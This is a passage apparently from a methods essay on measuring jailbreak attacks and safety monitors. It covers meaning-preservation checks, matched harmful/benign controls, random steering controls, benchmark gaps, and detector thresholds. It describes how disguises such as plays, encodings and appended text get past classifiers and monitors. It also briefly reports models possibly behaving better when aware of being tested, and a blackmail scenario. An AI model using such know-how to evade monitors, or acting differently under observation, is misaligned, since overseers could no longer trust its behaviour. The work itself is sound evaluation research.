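The cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original text and the rewrite is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. A researcher sets a threshold, such as 0.8, and discards any rewrite that scores below it.

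This check can accept a change that reverses the request. "Write fifty honest reviews of this restaurant" differs from the fake-review request by one word and has the same topic, length and sentence structure. The same weakness had already appeared in synonym attacks. TextFooler screened its substitutions with a sentence encoder, but raters still weren't convinced that its output preserved the meaning. Counting changed words is no safer. Morris and colleagues give the example of Shakespeare's line about a summer's day, whose meaning changes when "summer's" becomes "winter's".

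The similarity check can also reject a rewrite that keeps the request's meaning. A two-page play in which one character dictates fifty fake reviews to another will score low against a one-line request for the same reviews, because most of the play is about something else. The better an attack disguises its request, the more likely a similarity threshold is to discard the attack. The thresholds that Morris and colleagues found with human raters, 0.9 and 0.98, suit single-word changes in reviews, and there is no reason to expect them to work for plays.

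Even a high similarity score can be uninformative. Golchin and Wetter (2026) warn in *Intent Laundering* that some embedding models give uniformly high scores because the lists of numbers they produce all point in roughly the same direction. The problem gets worse when many prompts begin with the same words, as harmful test prompts often do. A similarity of 0.9 would then mean little, since two unrelated requests might also score 0.9. They chose an embedding model that reduces this effect and compared the scores with those for school mathematics problems. The equivalent precaution for a fidelity check is to report each rewrite's similarity to other requests in the test set as well as to its own original.

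### Asking another model

A language model that reads both requests can detect that "honest" has replaced "fake", so researchers increasingly use one to compare them. The result depends on which differences they tell it to ignore. In *Jailbreak-R1* (2025), the model first infers the intent of the altered prompt, then checks whether this includes the original harmful intent. Its instructions require the main nouns and actions to be explicitly present but allow changes to background details.

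Whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning often depends on which details count as background. A request to "write restaurant reviews" keeps the main noun and action of the fake-review request and drops only the adjective "fake", but that adjective is what made the request harmful. A rewrite that implies the purpose without stating it may fail the test for explicit wording, even though any person would understand it. The same instructions can therefore be too lenient for some rewrites and too strict for others.

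*Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) used a multiple-choice test. A model read each altered prompt and tried to pick the original request from a list of 22 harmful ones. The researchers report 86.59% accuracy on 20 instances. Twenty picks couldn't produce that figure, but 381 correct picks out of 440 would, so they probably tested 20 templates with all 22 requests in each. Guessing would give about 4.5%, so the altered prompts kept a good deal of information about the originals.

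That information could be just the topic, though. The 22 requests came from separate categories of harm, and the model had to choose one of them. It would probably match a prompt asking for honest restaurant reviews with the fake-review request, the only one about reviews. Adding harmless requests on the same topics to the list would make the test much more demanding.

Golchin and Wetter instead use the model's reply to judge whether a rewritten prompt keeps its meaning. They rewrote harmful test prompts to remove openly incriminating language while keeping the malicious intent. Across ten models, the average success rate on the well-known AdvBench set rose from 3.86% with the original prompts to 87.54% after a single rewrite. They concluded that the models had been refusing because of the wording. That conclusion holds only if the rewrites kept the malicious intent, so it depends heavily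 on how reliable the check is.

Golchin and Wetter's judge, a language model, is given the original malicious intent and scores whether the reply serves it. If the rewrite has lost that intent, the reply should get a safer rating, which should lower the reported success rate. This is a stronger test than comparing the wording of the two requests. However, the same model, GPT-5.1, wrote the rewrites and judged the replies. If it misjudged a rewrite as faithful, it might misjudge the reply in the same way. Golchin and Wetter rightly compared its ratings with human ones. They work at Labelbox, a company that sells data labelling, so they have a commercial interest in showing that existing data sets are poor.

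Comparing intent and checking the reply can lead to different verdicts on a rewrite that looks innocent but still gets the attacker what they want. Suppose the red teamer asks for "fifty realistic customer testimonials to fill a page design". Nothing in this request suggests deception, so a comparison of intent might mark it as benign, but the reply could be fifty reviews ready to post. Comparing intent works better for testing whether a safeguard recognises malicious requests, and checking the reply for testing what an attacker can obtain. If the rewrite counts as a successful attack in the second kind of test, the developer may have no way to block it without also refusing web designers.

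### Asking people

Human raters can use background knowledge that a similarity score lacks, but they need careful instructions and some protection from bias. Wang and colleagues trained candidates on 20 unaltered examples and admitted only those who got at least 85% right. Between 33 and 70 of the 100 candidates for each task qualified. Without this screening, many votes on altered sentences would have come from people who often misjudged ordinary ones.

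*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) shows how a small blind check can work, though it tested altered replies rather than altered requests. The researchers changed harmful replies in ways that made automated judges reverse their verdict, and they needed to show that the replies were still harmful. Two annotators labelled 80 of the altered replies without seeing each other's answers and agreed on 75. After the researchers reviewed the other five, all 80 counted as harmful.

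This result was predictable, since the alterations never touched the harmful part of the text. But in two of the five disagreements, an opening that sounded like a refusal misled one of the annotators, just as it had misled the automated judges. A sample of 80 with no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. A rate that high would be negligible for an attack that succeeds half the time, but it could account for most of a reported success rate of 5%.

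The annotators had first labelled 12 known harmful items, of which one annotator recognised all 12 and the other 11. A fidelity check on requests should also include known harmless items, because someone who always answers "harmful" would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. It also helps to hide from raters whether the attack succeeded, because a rater who knows that the chatbot refused a request may take that as evidence that the request was harmful.

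### Was the original request harmful?

All these checks compare the altered request with the original, so they don't help if the original was harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found reason to doubt that all 160 prompts in one large comparison of jailbreaks were harmful. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts without any attack, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts didn't ask for anything the rules prohibited.

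The researchers read all ten prompts in the "political activities" category against the version of OpenAI's usage policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying with one prompt would clearly violate the policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly acceptable. The original study had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as notable because OpenAI explicitly prohibited political activities. But if each prompt counts equally, at most 10% of replies could violate the policy when only the clear violation is counted, and at most 80% when all the borderline prompts are counted too.

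Many of the prompts began with "Can you", so a model could reasonably take them as questions about its abilities. Some mentioned a campaign without saying that it was political, and Llama 3 answered one of these as a marketing question. The policy also banned "facilitating" certain activities, and people can disagree about whether general advice counts. The only clear violation was a question about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused to answer it.

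OpenAI has since revised the policy several times, so a prompt that was a violation when the researchers wrote it may not be one now. Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that nobody calibrates the prompts for difficulty across categories, so a model may get an easy test on adult content and a hard one on hate speech. A higher success rate in one category could then reflect the choice of prompts rather than a weaker safeguard.

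Disagreement over labels is common in larger collections too. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a data set for safety classifiers. They moved 12.3% from harmful to safe and 15.2% from safe to harmful. Moves from safe to harmful were more common for prompts with an adversarial disguise (18.7%) than for plain ones (7.0%), which suggests that the disguise caused the automated labelling to miss harmful prompts. The new labels aren't certain either, because the researchers merged "uncertain" answers with definite ones. A benchmark can therefore include harmless prompts that inflate the success rate and leave out harmful ones mislabelled as safe.

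Some base prompts are harmful but badly chosen. Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench relies on blatant phrases such as "without getting caught", which real attackers would avoid. It is also so repetitive that only 207 of its 520 prompts remained after they merged near-identical ones. A model that reliably refuses one request gets credit ten times if the request appears in ten versions, and a confidence interval that treats all 520 prompts as independent is much too narrow.

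### Plotting evasion against quality

Someone who attacks a detector needs the altered text or picture to remain usable. A student who wants an AI-written essay to pass as human work still has to hand in a readable essay. Some image generators add a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets software recognise their pictures later. An attacker who removes the watermark wants to keep the picture. Random words would probably not be labelled as AI-written, and a plain grey rectangle has no watermark, but neither is useful to the attacker.

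How much damage to the input is acceptable depends on the attacker's purpose. Morris and colleagues note that a plagiarised paper has to be grammatical, and that a sentence that seems natural in a young child's homework might look suspicious in an academic article. People who download a pirated document, like the viewers of the illegal boxing stream, tolerate obvious alterations. The quality limit should therefore be based on the threat model.

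A single quality score can also hide important damage. A paraphrased essay may be fluent but get its facts wrong, or be accurate but read strangely, so fidelity to the original and naturalness need separate measurements. Morris and colleagues tested naturalness by mixing real and altered film-review sentences and asking people which were which. The raters were right 69.2% of the time for TextFooler and 58.8% for the stricter version, where guessing would give 50%. For pictures, a pixel-by-pixel comparison can give a large difference when the whole image shifts slightly, which no viewer would notice, and a small difference when a face is smeared.

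Suppose one attack on the essay detector evades it 90% of the time but leaves essays that readers rate 2 out of 5, while another evades it 60% of the time and leaves essays rated 4. The first attack may be useless to a student despite its higher evasion rate. At a gentler setting, though, it might produce better essays and evade the detector 70% of the time. To compare the attacks at the same quality, the researcher has to run each one at several strengths and plot the evasion rate against the loss of quality, keeping the detector's alarm threshold fixed. If the curves cross, the better attack depends on how much loss of quality the attacker can accept.

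The TextFooler results give two points on such a curve. On single sentences from film reviews, the attack succeeded 86.6% of the time at an average meaning rating of 3.37, and 10.6% of the time at 4.18. Reporting only one of these points could make the classifier look either very vulnerable or fairly robust.

Averages can also mislead. An attack might leave 80 of 100 essays untouched and turn the other 20 into nonsense. The average quality would still be high and the detector would miss 20 essays, but nobody could hand those 20 in. The vertical axis should therefore show the share of items that both evade the detector and meet the quality limit, much as Qi and colleagues multiply their two scores. The curve also needs a starting point with no alteration, since a detector will miss some untouched AI-written essays, and only evasion above that level should count as the attack's effect.

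## Would any unusual input have had the same effect?

A researcher can misjudge why an altered request worked, even if the request kept its meaning. Suppose the chatbot writes fifty fake restaurant reviews when the request comes inside a two-page play. The play also makes the request longer, gives it an odd layout and buries the incriminating sentence in the middle. Any of these changes might have been enough without the fictional framing. To find out, the researcher needs confound controls.

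### The four-cell test

The simplest control is to alter harmless requests in the same way. The researcher sends the request for fake reviews both plainly and inside the play, then does the same with a harmless request, such as one for fifty questions to ask diners. Repeating this with many requests gives four blocking rates: plain harmful, altered harmful, plain harmless, and altered harmless.

Suppose a monitor blocks 95% of plain harmful requests and 2% of plain benign ones. With the play around them, it blocks only 60% of the harmful requests. What this means depends on the benign ones:

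| Requests | Harmful blocked | Benign blocked | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 2% | 93 points |
| In the play, case A | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| In the play, case B | 60% | 2% | 58 points |

The harm gap is the harmful blocking rate H minus the benign blocking rate B. The alteration changes it by:

gap lost = (H<sub>plain</sub> − B<sub>plain</sub>) − (H<sub>altered</sub> − B<sub>altered</sub>)

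The loss is 83 points in case A and 35 in case B. In case A, the monitor responds mostly to the form of the text and barely distinguishes harmful plays from harmless ones. In case B, it treats harmless plays as it treated harmless plain requests, but misses harm it used to catch. A test with only harmful requests would show the same 35-point drop in both cases.

Case B has a weakness because its benign rate of 2% can hardly fall any further. A monitor whose scores dropped for every play, harmful or not, could produce much the same numbers, and the researcher would have to reset the alarm threshold to check for this. With 100 different requests in each cell, the 95% margin of error on how much the gap shrank is about 15 points in case A and 11 in case B.

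The benign requests also have to resemble the harmful ones. If the harmful requests are about restaurants and the benign ones about algebra, the monitor may be responding to the topic rather than the harm. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) pairs each harmful request with a benign one, written by hand, that keeps the topic, grammatical form and type of output but removes the harmful goal.

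### Four models that seemed equally safe

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the four-cell test on four small open models. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching themes, and encoded them by replacing letters with look-alikes from another alphabet. The table shows the share of requests each model refused.

| Model | Plain: harmful / benign | Encoded: harmful / benign | Harm gap, plain → encoded |
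|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | 99% / 99% | 82 → 0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | 91% / 30% | 81 → 61 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | 93% / 48% | 79 → 45 points |
| Mistral 7B | 38% / 1% | 91% / 63% | 37 → 28 points |

All four models held up well on the encoded harmful requests, but Llama refused the encoded benign requests just as often, so its refusals no longer indicated whether a request was harmful. Qwen's refusals still separated most of the harmful requests from the benign ones. The attack made Mistral look much safer, but it increased refusals of benign requests even more than refusals of harmful ones. The gap between Mistral's two refusal rates narrowed so little that the change could be due to chance.

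Few legitimate users send text in this form, so a developer might be content for a model to refuse all of it. Zhang and colleagues take no position on that, but they object that the usual measure gives nearly the same score to a model that recognises harm and one that no longer tells harmful text from harmless text.

Each encoded request came inside a template that announced the encoding, so the researchers ran a further control with the template around ordinary text. The template alone raised Llama's refusals of benign requests from 10% to 83%, so Llama was mostly reacting to the announcement. For Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the changed letters caused the loss. Without this control, a researcher comparing plain and encoded prompts would have blamed the letters in both cases.

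A second encoding left Llama with an 18-point gap instead of none, so the total collapse was specific to one model and one encoding. Mistral refused everything in the second encoding, harmful or benign, because it couldn't read the characters. The four-cell test therefore also needs to check that the model understands the altered text, because otherwise a failure to read the text looks like a failure to recognise harm.

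Looking only at harmful requests can also hide an improvement. Tülu 3 has public versions from three stages of its safety training. Between the first and the last, refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which could be chance. Refusals of encoded benign requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap, the difference between the two refusal rates, grew from 20 percentage points to 46.

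This control takes little effort, but researchers seldom run it. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the input, and only one reported how often models refused benign requests transformed in the same way. In 2023, Wei and colleagues ran something close to this control, but with only one harmless prompt.

### Data sets with harmless jailbreaks

Researchers can also take disguised benign requests from WildJailbreak, a public data set from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). It has 50,050 plain harmful prompts, 50,050 plain benign ones, 82,728 disguised harmful ones and 78,706 disguised benign ones, labeled "adversarial benign". The adversarial benign prompts look like jailbreaks but contain no harmful request. One wraps a question about workplace bias against left-handed people in code words and talk of ignoring earlier rules.

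The researchers trained versions of a model on different parts of the set, then tested them on 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 250 disguised benign ones that they had held back:

| WildJailbreak data used in training | Attacks that succeeded | Disguised benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All four types | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful types only | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plain types only | 57.5% | 1.2% |

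Training on harmful prompts gave the lowest attack success rate, but the resulting model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Plain benign prompts would not have exposed this problem, because on a separate test of those the model refused 10.0%, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four types.

WildJailbreak is less controlled than Zhang and colleagues' experiment because its harmful and benign prompts aren't matched pairs. Its test prompts also came from the same process as its training prompts, so the 1.6% may not hold for unfamiliar disguises. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) extended the set by applying each of three further jailbreak techniques to 10,000 harmful and 10,000 benign queries, which makes it easier to compare harmful and benign prompts in the same disguise. *DACE* (2026) uses an attacking model to write new adversarial-benign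 prompts during safety training, to find harmless requests that the defending model wrongly refuses.

The problem persists in recent results on these prompts. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model refused WildJailbreak's adversarial-benign prompts in 17.5% of its replies. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard model that missed 3.30% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.05% of the benign ones. Its harm gap on disguised prompts, the difference between how often it flagged harmful and benign ones, was therefore about 88 points. We can't tell how much the disguise reduced its accuracy without its rates on comparable plain prompts.

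### Strange opponents that did not win

The four-cell test can't show that the play in particular cut the monitor's blocking rate from 95% to 60%. A recipe pasted in front of the request might have had the same effect. Testing this requires a matched random control, which is an input about as unusual as the attack but not optimised to defeat the safeguard.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used this kind of control with simulated robots, three years before the attack on KataGo. In one of the games, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained for hundreds of millions of steps against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers then trained a new blocker solely to beat this runner, with less than 3% as much training and no access to the runner's weights.

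The new blocker fell to the ground in contorted positions and never stood up. The runner lost 86% of its games against this blocker, compared with 47% against an ordinary one, and it often lost by falling over without being touched. One explanation was that the runner had never met an opponent lying on the ground and would have failed against any similarly unusual opponent.

Gleave and colleagues tested this with two other odd opponents, one that moved at random and one that didn't move its joints at all. Each won less than 1% of games in both You Shall Not Pass and a sumo-wrestling game, so being unfamiliar was not enough to beat these victims.

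The result was different in a penalty shootout called Kick and Defend, where the random and lifeless opponents won 30% to 50% of games. The goalkeeper wins if the kicker fails to score, so even a motionless goalkeeper can win through the kicker's mistakes. The trained attacker did considerably better than these controls, but only its advantage over them is evidence that its particular movements mattered.

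In a second experiment, Gleave and colleagues removed the supposed cause by hiding the blocker from the runner. They fixed the runner's reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value. The blocker moved exactly as before and could still physically get in the way.

| Runner in You Shall Not Pass | Loses to ordinary blocker | Loses to trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
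| Cannot see the blocker | 78% | about 1% |

Hiding an ordinary blocker made the runner worse, as you would expect, but hiding the attacker made the runner almost unbeatable. The attack must therefore have worked through what the runner saw. This is stronger evidence than the random opponents provide, because the attacker behaved the same way whether or not the runner could see it.

The random opponents were an imperfect control. When Gleave and colleagues compared activity in the victims' networks with activity during normal games, the attacker produced the least typical patterns, and the random opponent produced slightly more typical ones. That small difference is unlikely to explain a jump from under 1% to 86%, especially since some ordinary sumo opponents produced patterns as unlikely as the random opponent's.

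The same comparison is possible when an attacker alters the input directly. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared random noise with optimised changes to a game-playing program's input and found the optimised changes about ten times as effective.

### Matching a control to a written prompt

It is harder to tell whether two pieces of text are equally unusual. A researcher can match their length, layout and number of altered characters, but one may still be much easier to read than the other. The control must also keep the request intact. If scattering capitals through the request makes it unreadable, the chatbot won't write the reviews, and the play format will seem to have a special effect when it was only easier to read. The control should also get as many tries as the attack, since repeated sampling alone can produce successes.

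Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing different combinations of an attack's parts. Chowdhury and colleagues divided role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, then tested all eight combinations, from the request alone to the full prompt. They didn't change the wording or order of the parts they kept, and they ran every combination on both harmful and benign requests.

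They found that a part with little effect on its own could have a large effect when other parts were present. For example, adding the persona to a bare request might do nothing, but adding it to a request with a scenario might make the model comply. Testing each part alone could therefore lead a researcher to dismiss a real cause. The eight combinations still can't separate the effect of a persona's meaning from that of its length, because each part was a fixed block of text. Separating them would require a control passage of the same length with no persona.

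### Random edits of the same size

Some researchers edit a model's internal activity instead of its input. In activation steering, they add a list of numbers v, which they associate with a concept such as refusal, to the numbers h that the model has computed:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the edit. If the model then stops refusing, the researchers may conclude that v controls refusal. But a hard enough push in almost any direction might disrupt the model. The usual control swaps v for a random direction r, scaled to the same length:

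h′ = h + α|v| × (r ÷ |r|)

Comparing against one random direction isn't enough, since its effect could be large or small by luck. If the chosen direction has a bigger effect than all 99 random ones in a sample, there is a 1 in 100 chance of that happening by luck.

The control has to suit the kind of edit. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates a model's activations within a chosen plane instead of adding to them, and compares this with rotation in a random plane. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different words, and compared the effect with that of replacing random groups with the same number of heads in each layer. They matched the groups this way because replacing more heads, or heads in a more influential layer, could have a bigger effect whatever the heads did.

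Two edits of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measured how sharply a model's behaviour responds to small changes in different directions. The sharpest directions made up only 1% to 5% of a steering vector's squared length, but removing them typically cut the vector's sharpness to a quarter. A random edit of the same length that mostly misses those directions may therefore disturb the model too little to be a fair control.

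In a jailbreaking experiment, the sharp directions disrupted the model's behaviour whether the researchers added or subtracted them. This suggests reversing the edit as another control. If a direction represents refusal, adding it and subtracting it should have opposite effects. If both make the model erratic, the edit is acting as noise.

The choice of control also matters for pre-release safety tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 to make it less likely to mention that it was being tested. This sometimes increased the rate of misaligned responses. The model may have been behaving well partly because it recognised the test, or the steering may have damaged its good behaviour directly.

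Other researchers repeated this kind of experiment on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. According to the news site gentic.news, steering vectors on unrelated subjects, such as the placement of shelves, changed the blackmail rate as much as vectors about evaluations. The site correctly concludes that unrelated vectors can't serve as a neutral baseline, but they were still a useful control because they showed that the change didn't depend on the vector being about evaluations. If this second-hand account is accurate, the GLM-5 result is poor evidence that awareness of the test was restraining the model. It doesn't settle what happened in Claude. Anthropic's report on its later model Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) again includes evaluation awareness in its safety assessment, so the choice of control still matters in practice.

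### What the MLCommons benchmark compares

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, published in October 2026, runs two of the four cells. Maple and colleagues sent its harmful requests to eight systems with public weights, first in plain form and then altered by jailbreaks. They built twelve attacks and dropped one from the results because their automated judge couldn't handle it. The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

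Resilience Gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

Across all eight systems, the average rate of unsafe replies rose 7.57 percentage points under attack, from 11.08% to 18.65%. It rose by about 21 points on average in the three smaller systems but fell in Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6.

The plain requests changed the picture for individual hazards as well:

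| Hazard | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, attacked | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

The attacks increased unsafe replies about violent crimes but, on average, not about sexual content, even though the two categories had similar rates of unsafe replies under attack. The systems had almost always handled plain requests about violent crimes safely, so nearly all the unsafe replies to attacks in that category were new. Maple and colleagues point out that attacks have more refusals to overcome where systems normally refuse most.

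The type of attack mattered too. Role-play and templates drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding tricks, small disturbances to the text and direct orders to override the rules were all between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the 11.08% for plain requests. The results for encodings and disturbances suggest that making text strange had much less effect than giving it a convincing frame, but they are only a rough control because, as Maple and colleagues note, some systems may have failed to decode the altered request.

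MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports a much larger average drop, 19.81 points, for the earlier version 0.5. Of the 39 text models in that version, 35 received a lower safety grade under attack. Maple and colleagues caution against reading the smaller drop in version 1.0 as progress, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions.

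The judge's errors are another reason for caution. On replies that people had labelled, it marked 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. At that error rate, it would have marked at least 37.9% of the benchmark's replies as unsafe even if all were safe, but the overall rate under attack was only half that. It must therefore have made fewer of these errors on the benchmark, perhaps because many replies were plain refusals. If it made them more often on replies to attacked prompts than on replies to plain ones, the reported Resilience Gap is too large.

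### Why a system can score better under attack

Maple and colleagues could not determine whether the three negative gaps came from misunderstood requests, judging errors or recognition of the attacks. Recognition could mean that a system identified the harmful request despite its disguise, or that its developer had trained it to reject anything resembling a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Maple and colleagues recommend considering safety scores together with capability scores, because a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe".

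The two missing cells would help to separate these explanations. If a system also refuses benign requests under the same attacks, it is reacting to the form of the attacks. If it tries to answer them but misses the point, it has probably misunderstood the altered requests. If it answers them properly while refusing the harmful ones, it is recognising harm despite the alteration. Only a misreading by the judge would need a separate check, since someone would have to read the replies to find it.

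When Zhang and colleagues encoded their requests, Mistral's refusals rose by 53 points for harmful requests and 62 points for benign ones. In a test that used only harmful requests, the 53-point rise would look like an impressive gain. Maple and colleagues say they may test refusals caused by the form of a jailbreak separately in future work.

### If the control works too

Suppose the play gets the chatbot to write fake reviews in 40% of attempts, and the same request with randomly scattered capitals does so in 38%. These results no longer support the claim that the drama causes the failure. But the safeguard still fails, and an attacker can now defeat it with less effort, so deleting the finding because "anything works" would hide the more serious problem.

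If the capitals worked 25% of the time instead, the play's advantage would be 15 percentage points. The researcher could attribute those 15 points to something about the play, though not yet to the drama in particular, and report the other 25 as general fragility.

The attack becomes easier only if the attacker can make the random change, and an outside user can't edit a model's activations. But if random edits stop a monitor from flagging harm, the developer learns that the monitor may be unreliable when the model's activity is unfamiliar.

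The developer could repair a general weakness by training the chatbot on many kinds of disguise. But the WildJailbreak results show that if all the disguised examples are harmful, the model can learn to refuse disguised requests even when they are harmless.

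## Did the monitor miss the harm or only lose its calibration?

When a monitor misses harmful requests written as plays, the four-cell test can't always show whether the monitor no longer scores harmful plays higher than harmless ones or merely gives every play a lower score. To find out, the researcher has to look at the scores as well as the flags.

### From a score to a flag

Most monitors give each input x a score s(x), which is higher for inputs that look more harmful, and flag every input that scores above a threshold τ. To choose τ, the operator usually scores a set of benign inputs and decides what share of them it is willing to flag. For a false positive rate of 1% on 1,000 benign inputs, τ goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores.

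The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that score above τ, the threshold that gives that false positive rate. Researchers fix the false positive rate because a monitor could otherwise reach any detection rate by flagging more inputs, harmful or not.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half:

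AUROC = P(s(harmful) > s(benign)) + ½ P(s(harmful) = s(benign))

AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scoring. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, even if many inputs cross the threshold as a result.

A change of style can have this effect. The simplest monitor of a model's internal activity is a linear probe, which multiplies the model's activations h by a list of weights w and adds a constant:

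s = w · h + b

Suppose that writing a request as a play adds the same vector d to the activations, whatever the request asks for. If the monitor is linear with weights w, every score then changes by w · d, so the ranking stays the same but the threshold is in the wrong place. If the play format instead weakens the activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, their scores overlap more and no threshold will separate them well.

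Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured a similar shift with a different cause. They kept a probe and its threshold fixed while replacing the underlying language model with a public update. In the worst of 18 cases, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. An operator who checked only AUROC would have missed the increase in false positives.

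### Resetting the threshold

Suppose a monitor flags 1% of ordinary benign inputs and catches 90% of harmful ones. A red teamer restyles the harmful inputs, and the monitor now catches only 40%. The researcher then restyles the benign inputs in the same way, as in the four-cell test, and moves the threshold until the monitor flags 1% of those. If detection rises to 85%, most of the drop came from lost calibration, but if it rises only to 45%, most of the drop came from the monitor's reduced ability to separate harmful inputs from benign ones.

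The table fills in the remaining numbers on the assumption that both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal, unchanging width:

| | Before restyling | Calibration lost | Signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs flagged, old threshold | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Benign inputs flagged, old threshold | 1% | about 0.02% | 0.7% |
| Harmful inputs flagged, reset threshold | 90% | 85% | 45% |
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.940 |

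A researcher who tests only harmful inputs sees the same 40% in both cases. Testing benign inputs as well reveals the difference, because the monitor flags almost none of them when all the scores have dropped. AUROC is much less sensitive and still looks excellent at 0.940, although the monitor catches fewer than half of the harmful inputs.

The share of the lost detection that the reset recovers is a convenient summary:

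share recovered = (rate after reset − rate before reset) ÷ (original rate − rate before reset)

This gives 45 ÷ 50, or 90%, in the first case and 5 ÷ 50, or 10%, in the second. A result of 50% would mean the restyling had done both kinds of damage.

Attackers can exploit either failure until someone fixes it, since 60% of restyled harmful inputs get past the live threshold in both cases. If the signal is gone, the developer has to retrain the monitor on restyled examples or add a second monitor. If only the calibration is gone, a lower threshold is enough for restyled inputs, but applying it to all traffic would flag about 15% of ordinary benign inputs in the bell-curve example. The operator would have to recognise the style and give it its own threshold, or turn the text back into ordinary prose before scoring it.

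Resetting the threshold also requires many benign inputs. With only 100, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the one or two that score highest. Even if the monitor flags 10 of 1,000 fresh benign inputs, the 95% confidence interval for the true false positive rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. The researcher should therefore choose the threshold on one set of restyled benign inputs and measure the false positive rate on another.

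### High AUROC, little detection

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such thresholds hold up on real traffic. The researchers ran four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals, plus a simple check for improbable text, on four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attack prompts came from twelve families of published jailbreaks. For each detector, the researchers set one threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and another on about 1,000 prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot. They then measured false positives on held-out real-user prompts.

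One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt with stored examples of benign and malicious prompts. Its threshold was chosen on Dolly to flag 5% of benign prompts, but it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real users' benign prompts, depending on the model. On a second set of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. Sampling error in a set of 200 could explain rates up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. MTK's excess also remained when the researchers compared calibration sets of equal size.

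The over-flagging had made the detectors look better at catching attacks. The results for a linear probe show how much:

| Model | Benign flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, real-user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Someone who compared Vicuna's first detection rate with its second might report that attacks had become almost twice as hard to catch, although neither the attacks nor the probe had changed.

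Even a correctly set threshold could miss most of the prompts from an attack. One attack family adds a block of text to the end of a harmful request. On Llama 2, MTK ranked these prompts above benign ones with an AUROC of 0.942, but caught only 11.4% of them when it flagged 5.4% of benign prompts. When it flagged 7.6% of benign prompts, it caught all of them. The attack prompts had nearly identical scores, most of them just below the first threshold. That threshold was already calibrated to the traffic, so recalibrating to the same false-alarm rate wouldn't help, but accepting slightly more false alarms would.

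Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish these operating-point failures from ranking failures. On Llama 3, a detector called HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 for the same family, so it usually scored the attacks as safer than benign prompts. No practical threshold would catch many of them. With a budget of 1%, the simple check for improbable text caught the whole family on three of the four models, but it caught only 9% to 17% of attacks on average across all twelve families. A monitor that performs poorly overall can therefore still catch attacks that another monitor misses.

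The researchers also ran 850 harmful requests with and without the added text. On Llama 2, the text reduced MTK's AUROC only from 0.979 to 0.940, but detection fell from 93.5% to 11.2%. Running benign requests with the same text would show whether the text lowers all scores or mainly those of harmful requests.

At a 1% budget, none of the detectors that use internal signals averaged more than 41.6% detection across the families, even though their average AUROC reached 0.962. These rates count every undetected attack prompt as a miss, even if the model would have refused it or given a useless answer, so they don't measure how much harm the detectors would prevent.

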